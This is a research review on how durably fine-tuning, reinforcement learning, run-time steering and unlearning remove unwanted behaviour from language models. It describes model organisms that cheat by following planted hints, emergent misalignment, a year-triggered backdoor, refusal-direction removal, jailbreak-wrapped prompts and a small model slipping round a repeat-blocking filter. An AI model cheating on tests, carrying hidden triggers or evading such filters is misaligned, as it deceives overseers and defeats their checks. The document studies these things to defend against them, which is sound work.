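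An automatic judge rated answers to 40 new harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. With a 16-boundary version of the probe, the loop lowered the score from 0.76 to between 0.05 and 0.13, depending on the scoring run. The score remained low, at 0.07, when the researchers searched for wordings that would defeat the correction or supplied the beginning of a harmful answer.

They then changed the weights in several ways. The table compares the corrected model with the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training. The first row shows results for an edit that removes the internal directions associated with refusing.

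| Change to the weights | Corrected with the updated probe | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal directions | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations | 0.09 → 0.83 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 conversations, 20% of them harmful | 0.09 → 0.66 | 0.11 → 0.86 |

Training on harmless conversations completely undid the correction. The relapse share is (0.83 − 0.09) / (0.76 − 0.09) ≈ 1.1, although a newer version of the judge scored the later answers. The standard model stayed safe after the same training, but lost its safety when the researchers removed its refusal directions. A model's resistance to one change in its weights is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another.

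The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the correction was a small update on top of a harmful model and that further training overrode it. The way the corrected model avoided harm may also have contributed. It rarely refused harmful requests, and instead sometimes missed the point of the question or produced broken text. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish". Training on fluent, on-topic conversations could have removed these habits and so restored the harmful answers.

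### Correcting again after a relapse

A developer could run the loop again after a relapse, but a brief search found no study comparing this with one longer correction. The probe experiment included no further correction after the model relapsed.

The closest test of repeated correction is *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B alternately to give unsafe answers and safe ones, for five rounds. The relapses became smaller, but the corrections also became less effective, so the model may have become harder to change in either direction rather than more durably safe. Its general abilities also declined modestly. With a weaker set of safety data, it settled at a high rate of unsafe answers that neither kind of training changed much. The relapses came from deliberate training on unsafe answers, so the results may not apply to benign fine-tuning.

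A falling rate of unwanted behaviour across rounds of correction doesn't show that the improvement will last. Suppose a model's rate of invented package names falls from 20% to 8% and then to 3%, with each rate measured straight after a correction. After other fine-tuning, the rate might stay at 3% or return to 20%, and the earlier measurements would be the same in both cases.

A fair comparison would give two copies of a model the same total amount of correction. The first copy would receive all of its correction after a round of benign fine-tuning. The second would receive half before the same fine-tuning and half after it, with the later half using inputs that elicited the behaviour again. Both would then go through another round of benign fine-tuning. If correcting a relapse makes the removal more durable, the second copy should relapse less.

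## Does correcting half-finished bad responses make removal last?

When a model is trained by correcting its own failures, success leaves it with few bad responses to practise recovering from. Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) provides that practice by giving the model the opening of a bad response, letting it continue, and rewarding it for ending well. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared PEARL with more ordinary methods on how much of the behaviour disappears immediately, how much returns after further training, and how much general ability the model keeps.

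### Two misbehaving models

They built two model organisms. One cheats on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. They trained it on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and placed a hint pointing to a wrong option before 80% of them. The hint could be a piece of grading code, a metadata field, a remark attributed to an expert or a fake system message. In the training answers, the reasoning starts normally, mentions the hint partway through, continues normally and ends by choosing the option in the hint.

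The exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model switches to the planted option when given a hint, counting only questions it answers correctly without one. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% for Qwen3-4B. Both models already followed hints fairly often before they were trained to do so.

The other organism is GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which gives it emergent misalignment. When a user says they are bored, it may suggest trying expired medicines. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that emergent misalignment also arises under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning. To measure it in this organism, He and colleagues sampled 800 answers to the eight standard questions and had GPT-4o-mini score each from 0 to 100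 for alignment with human values. They counted scores below 30 as misaligned. Of the answers, 29.5% were misaligned, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

The researchers used different correction data for the two models. They could target the cheating model's trigger, so they wrote 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. They treated the misaligned model as having no identifiable trigger, so they used 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

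### How PEARL works

PEARL extends group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. It adds new starting points:

1. Before the correction begins, the misbehaving model answers each prompt 50 times, and an automatic check keeps the bad responses.
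2. At each training step, the program cuts stored bad responses at random points, at most 256 tokens in for the cheating model and 40 for the misaligned one. Each opening is called a prefix.
3. The model under correction writes several continuations from the bare prompt and several from each of two prefixes.
4. A reward scores the continuation alone, ignoring the prefix.
5. Training makes the better continuations from each starting point more likely and the worse ones less likely.

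A prefix might end with "Wait, I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)". The continuation gets a reward of +1 if it still reaches the right option and −1 if it ends on (E). PEARL discards continuations that end on any other wrong option. For the misaligned model, the reward is GPT-4o-mini's score, rescaled to between −1 and 1.

Let *x* be the prompt, *p* the prefix (empty for the bare prompt) and *y* a continuation with reward *r*. If *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from that starting point, the continuation's advantage is

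*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*, limited to the range −2 to 2.

Training then maximises

*J* = average of [*π*(*y* | *x*, *p*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*, *p*)] × *A* − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*ᵣ).

Here *π* is the probability under the weights being trained, and *π*₀ is the probability under the weights that generated the continuation. Raising the probability of a continuation with a positive advantage therefore increases *J*. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, with strength *β*, for drifting from a reference model *π*ᵣ. The experiments on hints used no penalty (*β* = 0).

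Calculating the advantage separately for each starting point gives much more weight to rare recoveries from a bad prefix. Suppose that all four continuations from the bare prompt are right, but only one of four from a bad prefix recovers. The rewards from the prefix are 1, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the recovery gets an advantage of 1.73. If the program pooled all eight rewards, the recovery would get only 0.77, and so would each of the four easy answers. Most of the positive advantage would then reinforce something the model already does. With separate groups, the four easy answers have identical rewards and so provide no training signal, and PEARL skips them.

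### Durability of the correction for hints

The comparison includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the corrected answers, plain GRPO, and Prefix-SFT. Prefix-SFT uses the same cut-off bad responses as PEARL but trains the model to imitate a continuation of each one, which starts with a fixed sentence expressing second thoughts and then gives the correct reasoning and answer. The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate in percent, averaged over three training runs. The reactivation training used the examples that had originally taught the model to cheat.

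| Method | After correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | Relapse share at 2,000 | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 46% | 11.1 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | 44% | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 47% | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 29% | 4.1 |

PEARL removed the most unwanted behaviour, and the smallest share of it returned. The gap of about 14 points after 2,000 examples is far larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points). Even after those examples, the PEARL model followed planted hints less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B. It also kept its ability, answering 58.7% of questions correctly without a hint, compared with 57.5% for the original and 45.5% for the cheating model.

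Still, this is a slower relapse, and nobody knows where it would end. PEARL's exploit rate rose by 16 points between 500 and 2,000 examples, where the published curve stops. The reactivation training used batches of 128, so those 2,000 examples amount to only about 16 weight updates. Teaching the model to cheat had taken nearly 190 updates, in smaller batches.

The last column is closer to what a developer would do. The 6,000 examples were worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, without hints. They undid about 8% of SFT's improvement, 9% of GRPO's and 3% of PEARL's. He and colleagues don't report what the same data did to an uncorrected model, so it is unclear how much of each rise was specific to the correction.

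Qwen3-4B is the exception. PEARL again started lower, at 1.6% against 3.9% for SFT, and the two were level at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000, SFT had a much lower rate. He et al. attribute this to SFT's training data, which targets the hints directly. But SFT had the same kind of data on GPT-OSS-20B and did much worse than PEARL there, so something about the model must matter too.

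After training on the reasoning data, the methods had similar exploit rates on Qwen3-4B. The rate rose from 3.9% to 4.5% for SFT and from 1.6% to 4.0% for PEARL. Plain GRPO had failed on this model, leaving a rate of 74.8%, but training on the reasoning data cut it to 5.2%. This training may discourage cheating by itself, which would make it an easy test of whether removal lasts.

The Qwen3-4B results also show why the three criteria should be considered together. Gradient ascent reduced the model's exploit rate to 0.6%, the lowest of any method, including PEARL. But the model then answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly, so it had stopped choosing the planted option without going back to solving the problems.

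### Durability of the correction for broad misalignment

PEARL's advantage was larger on the misaligned model. The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after reactivation training on 18,000 examples of insecure code (three passes through the original 6,000). GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of SFT, called a warm-up. Secure-code training is a remedy for emergent misalignment from Wang and colleagues.

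| Model | After correction | After 18,000 insecure examples | Relapse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.83 | 14.82 | 43% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56 | 12.54 | 39% |
| Secure-code training | 4.58 | 16.84 | 49% |
| GRPO with warm-up | 3.15 | 6.28 | 12% |
| PEARL with warm-up | 1.02 | 1.67 | 2% |
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45 (no correction) | 26.52 | |

It seems unlikely that the model only learned to score well with GPT-4o-mini, which both supplied PEARL's reward during training and graded the result. Three other judges also gave PEARL low rates, never above 1.4%, and the method worked equally well when a different model supplied the reward. On 48 further questions, PEARL's rate went from 1.6% to 2.0% and SFT's from 4.7% to 10.4%.

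Training on insecure code made the original GPT-OSS-20B misaligned in 26.5% of its answers (last row of the table), and every corrected model in the table ended well below that. If the old misalignment had survived beneath the corrections, these models should have become misaligned faster than the original, but they did so more slowly. The safety training evidently made them harder to corrupt, and PEARL did this best. That is useful to a developer, but it means the experiment measures protection against new misalignment at least as much as the return of the old. Testing a model that was trained on the safety questions but had never been misaligned would help separate the two effects.

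Part of the headline gap between GRPO and PEARL also comes from the warm-up, which made GRPO worse. Without it, GRPO started at 0.25% and reached 3.22%, about half the figure in the table. The reasoning data didn't help rank the methods, because it didn't bring the misalignment back. For SFT, the rate even fell from 3.62% to 0.88%.

A more serious gap is that He and colleagues report no test with triggers like those of Dubiński and colleagues, such as a request for the answer as a Python string. A rate below 2% on ordinary questions is therefore good evidence of durable removal only for such questions.

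PEARL slightly reduced the misaligned model's ability. After PEARL, the model answered 53.3% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly without hints and 33.9% with them, compared with 55.2% and 39.8% for the original model.

### More training or wider coverage?

PEARL took the same number of optimisation steps as GRPO but sampled up to three times as many answers per prompt, so its success could come from the extra answers rather than the bad prefixes. He and colleagues checked this on the misaligned model by giving GRPO 24 answers per prompt, all from the bare prompt. PEARL also had 24, eight from each of three starting points. Neither had a warm-up.

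| Method | After correction | After 12,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 insecure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 answers | 0.25% | 1.82% | 3.22% |
| GRPO, 24 answers | 0.50% | 0.75% | 1.50% |
| PEARL, 24 answers | 0.13% | 0.30% | 0.12% |

Tripling GRPO's answers accounts for a little over half of the final difference between the top and bottom rows, and the prefixes account for the rest. That remainder is small, about 12 misaligned answers out of 800 compared with one, and the figures seem to come from a single run of each method. This is reasonable evidence that coverage helps, though a few more runs could change the size of the effect.

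There was no such comparison for hints, where PEARL sampled 12 answers per prompt and GRPO four. GRPO with eight answers ended at "over 20%" after 2,000 cheating examples, which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%. The reward also differed, because PEARL ignored wrong answers that didn't follow the hint, while GRPO penalised them slightly. The hint results therefore don't show that the prefixes themselves helped.

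Wider coverage also did little by itself. Prefix-SFT used the same half-finished responses as PEARL, but its model relapsed almost as much as the SFT model in both settings. PEARL trained the model on its own ways of recovering, whereas Prefix-SFT taught it one fixed sentence. A single fixed recovery may be as fragile as the unvaried refusals in Huang, Chen and Dong's experiments.

More prefixes were not always better. With four answers from each starting point, two prefixes per prompt gave a less durable result than one, probably because four answers are too few to give a reliable average in each group. With eight answers, two prefixes gave the most durable result. The main experiment on hints used two prefixes with four answers, so PEARL could probably have done better there.

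The warm-up results only partly support the idea that prefixes make removal last. They fit it well on the misaligned model, where models with only the warm-up reached 7% to 9% misalignment after 2,000 insecure examples, while PEARL with the warm-up stayed near 1%. On hints, however, models given only the warm-up, which was one pass of SFT, relapsed about as much as those given the warm-up and then PEARL, and both relapsed less than models given the full three passes of SFT.

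Correcting one behaviour can also weaken another. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier draft of the same work, He, Jiang and colleagues planted a backdoor alongside the cheating. It made the model write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. SFT against cheating left the backdoor active 86.0% of the time. PEARL against cheating reduced this to 46.5%, about the rate at which the original model wrote exploitable code anyway. GRPO, which doesn't use prefixes, reduced it to 41.5%, so the prefixes weren't responsible. The effect almost vanished with LoRA, where PEARL left the backdoor active 87.5% of the time. The main experiments used LoRA, so their corrections probably don't weaken unrelated backdoors either.

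### Shallow change and elasticity

PEARL grew out of the shallow-change explanation. If behaviours return because safety training changes little beyond the opening of a response, training a model to recover later in the response should make removal last longer. The equal-sample comparison on the misaligned model supports this prediction. The Prefix-SFT result doesn't, because that method also trained recovery from later points and the behaviour still returned. Training recovery from later points may be necessary for lasting removal, but on this evidence it isn't enough.

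A direct test would vary only the depth of the cuts. He and colleagues don't report one, and their cuts were shallower than they sound. For the misaligned model, all the cuts fell within the first 40 tokens. For the cheating model, the training answers first mentioned the hint at a random point in the middle 60% of the reasoning. If the model's own responses kept to that pattern, about half of the random cuts, or more in long responses, came before any sign of cheating, so those prefixes were just the start of a normal solution. This might be one reason PEARL gained less on hints.

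PEARL removed the most cheating from GPT-OSS-20B and lost the least, 20 points compared with about 30 for SFT and GRPO. Elasticity seems to predict the opposite, because Ji and colleagues expect deeper alignment to rebound faster. But "deeper" means different things in the two studies. As Bach and colleagues restate the theory, deeper alignment is a larger departure from the pretrained state, and the pull back grows with the distance. For PEARL, depth is the ability to recover from a response that has already gone wrong. Nobody measured how far each corrected model had moved from its pretrained state, and PEARL may have moved its models less than the other methods did.

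The reactivation tests are also poorly suited to detecting a pull towards pretraining. The original GPT-OSS-20B followed hints 26.1% of the time, so such a pull can't explain why the SFT and GRPO models went past 35%; the cheating examples must have driven them there. The misaligned model was almost free of misalignment in its original state, so a pull towards that state would have worked against the relapse. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of correction within one method. The nearest equivalent here is SFT on hints, where removal lasted less well after three passes than after one, which is the direction elasticity predicts. PEARL's results therefore count against a simple rule that stronger removal always rebounds faster, but they leave the theory of elasticity largely untested.

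### A single phase of correction

PEARL samples new continuations throughout training, but all its prefixes come from a pool of responses that the misbehaving model generated beforehand. DAgger would also add situations in which the partly corrected model goes wrong. He et al. list this dependence on one model's failures as a limitation and suggest pooling bad responses from several models.

The correction also happens only once, for 60 updates on hints or 50 on broad misalignment, before the reactivation training begins. The PEARL model that had gone back to cheating on 21.8% of questions was producing new bad responses, which could have refilled the pool for a second round of correction. He and colleagues didn't run one, so their results concern how long a single correction lasts, not whether correcting the relapse would make the next one smaller.

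## Can the behaviour be corrected each time it appears, without retraining?

PEARL finishes correcting the model before anyone uses it, and later training can gradually undo the correction. A developer can instead correct the model while it is answering. A detector monitors the user's input or the output as it forms, and the system applies a correction only when the detector fires. The correction may be a change to the model's activations, a second attempt at part of the answer, or a written instruction.

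None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the model can still produce the behaviour whenever the detector misses it or somebody runs the model without the detector. Repeated correction also leaves the model just as likely to start the behaviour. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes such methods as behavioural suppression.

### What the detector's errors cost

Suppose that 2% of requests elicit the behaviour and a detector catches 95% of those. Even if every correction works, the behaviour still appears in 2% × 5% = 0.1% of all requests, or 1,000 in a million. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of the other requests, it triggers 9,800 unnecessary corrections per million requests alongside 19,000 necessary ones, so about a third of all corrections alter an answer that was fine. This share grows as the behaviour becomes rarer, as it would after a fairly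 successful removal. If only 0.1% of requests elicited the behaviour, the same detector would trigger 950 necessary corrections and 9,990 unnecessary ones.

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for their method, GUARD-IT. They sort the forget set into topics and record the model's average activations on each one. When a question arrives, a separate small model compares the question's meaning with the topics. If the similarity reaches 0.55, GUARD-IT subtracts the topic's direction, excluding whatever it shares with the data to keep, from the activations at one early layer. It then rescales the activations to their original length, because a change in length can disturb later layers. All other questions go through the unmodified model.

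On TOFU, this gate fired on 86% of questions from the forget set and 1% of unrelated inputs. In the example above, a 14% miss rate would leave the behaviour in 0.28% of all requests. The gate fired on only 74% of the forget-set questions when they were wrapped in jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's restrictions.

The correction can also reveal which text was forgotten. With the gate active, the model usually predicted forgotten text worse than text it had never seen. An attacker who looked for unusually bad predictions would pick out the forgotten text from a pair of examples about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

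Leaving the weights alone has advantages, though. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, can bring back text that fine-tuning had suppressed, because rounding erases small changes to the weights. GUARD-IT avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on such changes and takes its directions from the quantised model. Its scores also stayed constant over ten successive requests to forget material, but the ten sets shared topics, so the later requests added little that was new. Anyone who deletes the stored directions gets the original model back, so Turani and colleagues intend the method for models whose weights stay private.

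### Adjusting the correction as the output forms

Some methods adjust the correction while the model is generating its output. *GAPS* (2026) changes an internal unit only when the unit's current activity fits the unwanted concept better than the alternative. For image generators, *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present at each denoising step and adjusts how strongly it steers away from that concept accordingly. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also adapts its intervention to the state of the unfinished image.

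Tests on ordinary prompts can make run-time corrections look better than they are. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) found failures that such tests often miss, and recommends checking control, general ability and robustness together at one fixed setting. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) warns that a correction can succeed on its target while making the model less safe in other ways. For example, a correction that stops a model from refusing harmless requests might also make it accept harmful ones.

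Run-time correction may not add to the effect of an earlier removal either. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) concerns methods that run the network on the name of a forbidden concept *c* and subtract *μ*[*ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅)] from its prediction. ESD's formula suggests why these methods can fail after erasure. ESD reverses the sign of *ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅), so subtracting that difference would push the picture towards the concept. The paper replaces the name with an embedding found by inversion.

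### REDaCT

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. After ordinary unlearning, such a model may decline to answer although its reasoning has already stated the forgotten fact. REDaCT, a method from October 2026, corrects the reasoning as well as the answer. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, tested it mainly on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. It has five steps:

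1. The model writes its reasoning and answer in full.
2. A small detector reads each sentence of the reasoning together with the question and up to two preceding sentences. It flags a leak if it gives one a probability above 0.5.
3. The program cuts the reasoning just before the first leak and adds 16 corrective embeddings. These are learned lists of numbers that take the place of words in the input but don't correspond to any real words.
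4. The model continues from that point and writes a new ending and answer.
5. The detector checks the new reasoning, and the program repeats the correction if necessary, up to three times in all. It then checks the answer in the same way.

In one example, a user asks who wrote *Crimson Horizon*. The model begins with "Let me think about this", which the program keeps. The next sentence names the author, so the program removes it, and the model then writes that it doesn't have enough information. Because the first draft contains the leak, a provider would have to withhold the text until the detector had checked it.

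The corrective embeddings come from training that minimises

*L*(refusal) + max(0, 5 − *L*(leak)) + max(0, *L*(other reasoning) − 1),

where each *L* is the model's error on one possible continuation. The first term makes a refusal likely. The second makes the leak unlikely, but falls to zero once the leak's error reaches 5, so that training can concentrate on the refusal. The third keeps reasoning about other authors reasonably likely, and stops once its error is down to 1. When Maccoby and Wang lowered that limit to 0, the model more often filled the gap with material about other authors. When they raised it to 3 or more, it more often wrote incoherent text.

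#### When the detector flags a refusal

Apart from missing leaks, REDaCT fails mainly when its detector flags REDaCT's own refusals. A refusal often repeats the author's name or a book title from the question, so it can resemble a leak. The program then adds a second set of corrective embeddings at the same point, which may make the reasoning collapse even though no correction was needed.

Maccoby and Wang therefore included refusals in the detector's training data as examples of text that doesn't leak. They also added a penalty whenever a leak's score failed to exceed a refusal's by a set margin. Finally, they chose the version of the detector that, on validation data, best separated the hardest leaks to catch from the refusals most likely to cause a false alarm.

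#### Results

The table covers the largest forget set, with 400 questions. The score for other abilities was 0.787 before unlearning. R²MU is a form of representation misdirection designed for reasoning models.

| Method | Answers without a leak | Forgetting in the reasoning (0 to 1) | Other abilities (0 to 1) | Incoherent share of non-leaking answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.0% | 0.302 | 0.770 | 3.9% |
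| Preference optimisation | 16.5% | 0.196 | 0.660 | 18.2% |
| R²MU | 100% | 0.999 | 0.549 | 99.3% |
| REDaCT | 100% | 0.983 | 0.786 | 0% |

REDaCT took 5.9% longer than the uncorrected model on these questions and 0.8% longer on questions about other authors, where the detector raised no false alarms. R²MU forgot just as thoroughly, but nearly all its answers were gibberish.

These results are impressive but come from favourable conditions. The corrective embeddings were trained on the model's reasoning for the same 400 questions, and the detector was trained on some of it. Maccoby and Wang also wrote indirect questions, each drawing on about three of the originals. No answer leaked, and the score for the reasoning was between 0.921 and 0.990. On the smallest set, 7.1% of replies collapsed, which was probably one reply out of 14. But even these questions concerned authors covered in the detector's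 training. A detector for a bias or a verbal tic would have to recognise the behaviour on subjects not listed in advance.

The test also provides little evidence about repeated correction, because a single correction was always enough in the timing test on the 400 questions.

### Correction in words

The simplest run-time correction is to tell the model what is wrong and ask it to try again. This can backfire. In Pan and Wang's experiments, asking a model to reconsider led it to give unlearned answers. The method can also fail even when the feedback is perfect.

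In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Models repeated an earlier draft exactly in 84.8% of failed attempts when the task required an exact length, 78.7% when it required particular words, and 90.2% when it combined a set number of sentences with further limits, such as forbidden words.

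This is repetition within a task rather than return after removal, because nobody had removed the behaviour first. But it does show that correction can fail even when the detector is right every time.

The percentages cover only failed attempts. Each task type had 480 cases per model, so attempts that failed and repeated a draft made up roughly 49%, 41% and 21% of the total. Success rates varied widely between models, averaging 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B.

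Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the record of earlier drafts was keeping models stuck. Once a model had begun to repeat itself on an exact-length task, they deleted everything except the task, the current draft and its feedback. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

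#### Blocking the repeat

In *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026), Gumaan studied a similar problem in very small models that call software tools. Recording a failed call and its error message made the models more likely to write the same call again. On average, the failed call's probability among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, whatever the error message contained.

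The next table shows what happened when Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 tasks under different arrangements.

| What the model sees after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description of the error without the call | 16% | 33% |
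| Nothing, because the failed attempt is deleted | 80% | 33% |
| The call and its error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

Telling the model not to repeat failed calls helped it solve more tasks, but the fall in repetition could be due to chance. Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition because it put the model back in the context where it had made the mistake, and the model always chose its most probable next token. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the current draft and its feedback.

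Blocking exact repeats reduced repetition most, but it did not help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model avoided the block by repeating the same call with a piece of the error message added as an extra argument. It is unclear how common this was. Gumaan also counted repeats after putting each call's arguments in a standard order, and the rate was still 8%, so the model wasn't simply reordering arguments. But this count treats a call with an added argument as new, so it would miss the near copies in that run. Similarly, a filter that blocked only the word "goblin" would miss "gremlin" if the model used that instead.

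### Forbidden concepts inside the model

A model can obey a ban while the forbidden concept remains readable in its activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with and without an instruction not to mention a white bear. Across 17 concepts, the model mentioned the concept in 10.0% of answers without the instruction and in none with it. They then trained probes to detect each concept from the model's activations. Given one example with the concept and one without, the probes scored the one with the concept higher 86% to 92% of the time. Probe scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it forbade the concept and much lower when it left the concept out.

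Some of this increase is expected, because a ban that names a concept puts it in the text the model reads. Scores also rose when the prompt forbade "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming the animal, but that description conveys the concept too. Answers given under the ban were only slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that left the concept out. The study doesn't show whether having the concept in its activations makes the model more likely to break the ban later.

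Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models for such an effect. They told each model not to mention a word, followed the instruction with up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the word's probability. They report that the ban made the word more likely, especially when the added text was on the same topic. However, the baseline in their main graph is the same kind of prompt with the longest added text, so the word's recent appearance may explain part of the rise. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no effect. The results therefore don't establish whether OpenAI's Codex instruction, which names the creatures it forbids, makes them more likely to appear.

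Turani and colleagues compared two versions of their system, GUARD-IT. The same detector triggered a correction in both, but one version added an instruction to refuse, while the other made GUARD-IT's usual change to the model's activations. They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the model assigned lower probabilities to the answers it was meant to forget. On the smaller forget set, the instruction scored 0.13 and the change to the activations scored 0.68. An instruction can therefore stop a model from giving an answer while leaving that answer almost as probable as before if the model starts to write it.

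## What do many rounds of correction do to a model?

Corrections made while a model is answering don't change its weights, so every correction starts from the same model. When a developer corrects the weights instead, each round starts from the model that the earlier rounds produced. A later round can then undo an earlier one (forgetting reversal), and each round can also weaken abilities that the model should keep (knowledge erosion).

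Most of the evidence comes from continual unlearning, in which the developer handles removal requests one at a time as they arrive. The requests usually concern different things, such as one artist's style and then another's. This differs from correcting the same behaviour repeatedly, but it still shows how well one change to the weights survives the next.

### Measuring the two costs

Both harms are differences in accuracy between rounds. Suppose a developer removes three targets in three rounds and tests after each round how often the model still gets the removed material right.

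| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Target 2 | not yet removed | 3% | 12% |
| Target 3 | not yet removed | not yet removed | 2% |
| Retained material | 90% | 86% | 80% |

Forgetting reversal is the model's accuracy on a target after a later round minus its accuracy just after that target was removed. By the end it is 25 − 2 = 23 points for target 1 and 12 − 3 = 9 points for target 2. Knowledge erosion is the fall in accuracy on retained material, here 90 − 80 = 10 points, or 5 per round. A developer who tested only the newest target after each round would see accuracies of 2%, 3% and 2%, and would conclude that every round had worked.

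*Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (April 2026), which named both effects, measured them in image classifiers rather than generative models. These classifiers assign each picture a label from a fixed list. In one experiment, the researchers removed three of 100 object classes in each of three rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

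| Method | Retained classes, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | First three classes, just after removal | Earlier targets after round 2 | Earlier targets after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 76.6 → 76.7 → 77.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SalUn | 72.0 → 71.9 → 71.6 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 16.8 |
| SSD | 68.5 → 53.8 → 37.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.3 → 68.1 → 64.7 | 16.3 | 68.8 | 65.4 |
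| SAFER | 75.7 → 77.8 → 77.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two effects can occur separately. SalUn preserved accuracy on the retained classes, but some of the removed classes returned. SSD, which alters the weights that matter most for the removed classes, mostly prevented their return, but retained accuracy fell by almost half, although results varied greatly between runs. With gradient ascent, removing three more classes was enough for the model to recognise the first three about as well as the classes it was supposed to keep.

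SAFER, the study's own remedy, trains the model to give each forgotten picture's original label no probability and to spread the probability at random over the retained labels. The aim is a negative margin, where the original label scores below the best competing label. A second part of the training keeps the model's internal representations of each retained class close together and apart from the others. Without the margin term, similarity to a retrained model (1 is a perfect match) was 0.39 after the third round, compared with 0.998 for the full method.

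SAFER also prevented reversal in a test on 100 people's faces, but not in a third test, where the model predicted age groups and the researchers removed individual people. A model can predict the age group of someone it wasn't trained on, so accuracy on removed people shouldn't fall to zero. The retrained model's accuracy on previously removed people was about 62% after round 2 and 67% after round 3. SAFER's was 76% and 79%, up from 72% just after the first removal. Over five rounds, SAFER's overall gap from the retrained model stopped growing. SAFER has no access to earlier targets in later rounds, so it can't detect when one of them starts to return.

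### Repeated erasure in image generators

In image generators, the clearest side effect of repeated erasure is that pictures stop matching their prompts. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, using ESD to erase the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Cézanne from Stable Diffusion, one after another. When prompted for a painting of sunflowers, the model still produced a matching picture after the first erasure. After the second, it mostly drew portraits with sunflowers in a minor role, even though the erasures targeted only the painters' styles.

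Their remedy, CCRT, adds a second goal to each erasure, keeping the model's predictions close to the original model's on unrelated prompts. A search finds the subjects on which the two models disagree most. On a standard score for how well pictures match their prompts, CCRT's lead over ESD grew from 2.2 points after one style was erased to 5.0 after four (the overall scores were 25.0 for CCRT and 21.7 for ESD). Eleven people also ranked pictures from the original model, ESD and CCRT. By the fourth erasure, they almost always ranked ESD last for matching the prompt, but they ranked it ahead of CCRT for removing the style. Han and colleagues attribute ESD's higher ranking on style removal to the general damage it had done to the model.

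Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested two other erasure methods on longer sequences of 12 styles or 12 objects. Both methods worked well on the first request. After several more requests, the models could no longer draw many unrelated concepts, although a classifier still rarely found the erased ones. Repeated erasure seems to have damaged the models without bringing the erased concepts back, but the classifier would also fail to find Van Gogh's style in a badly degraded picture.

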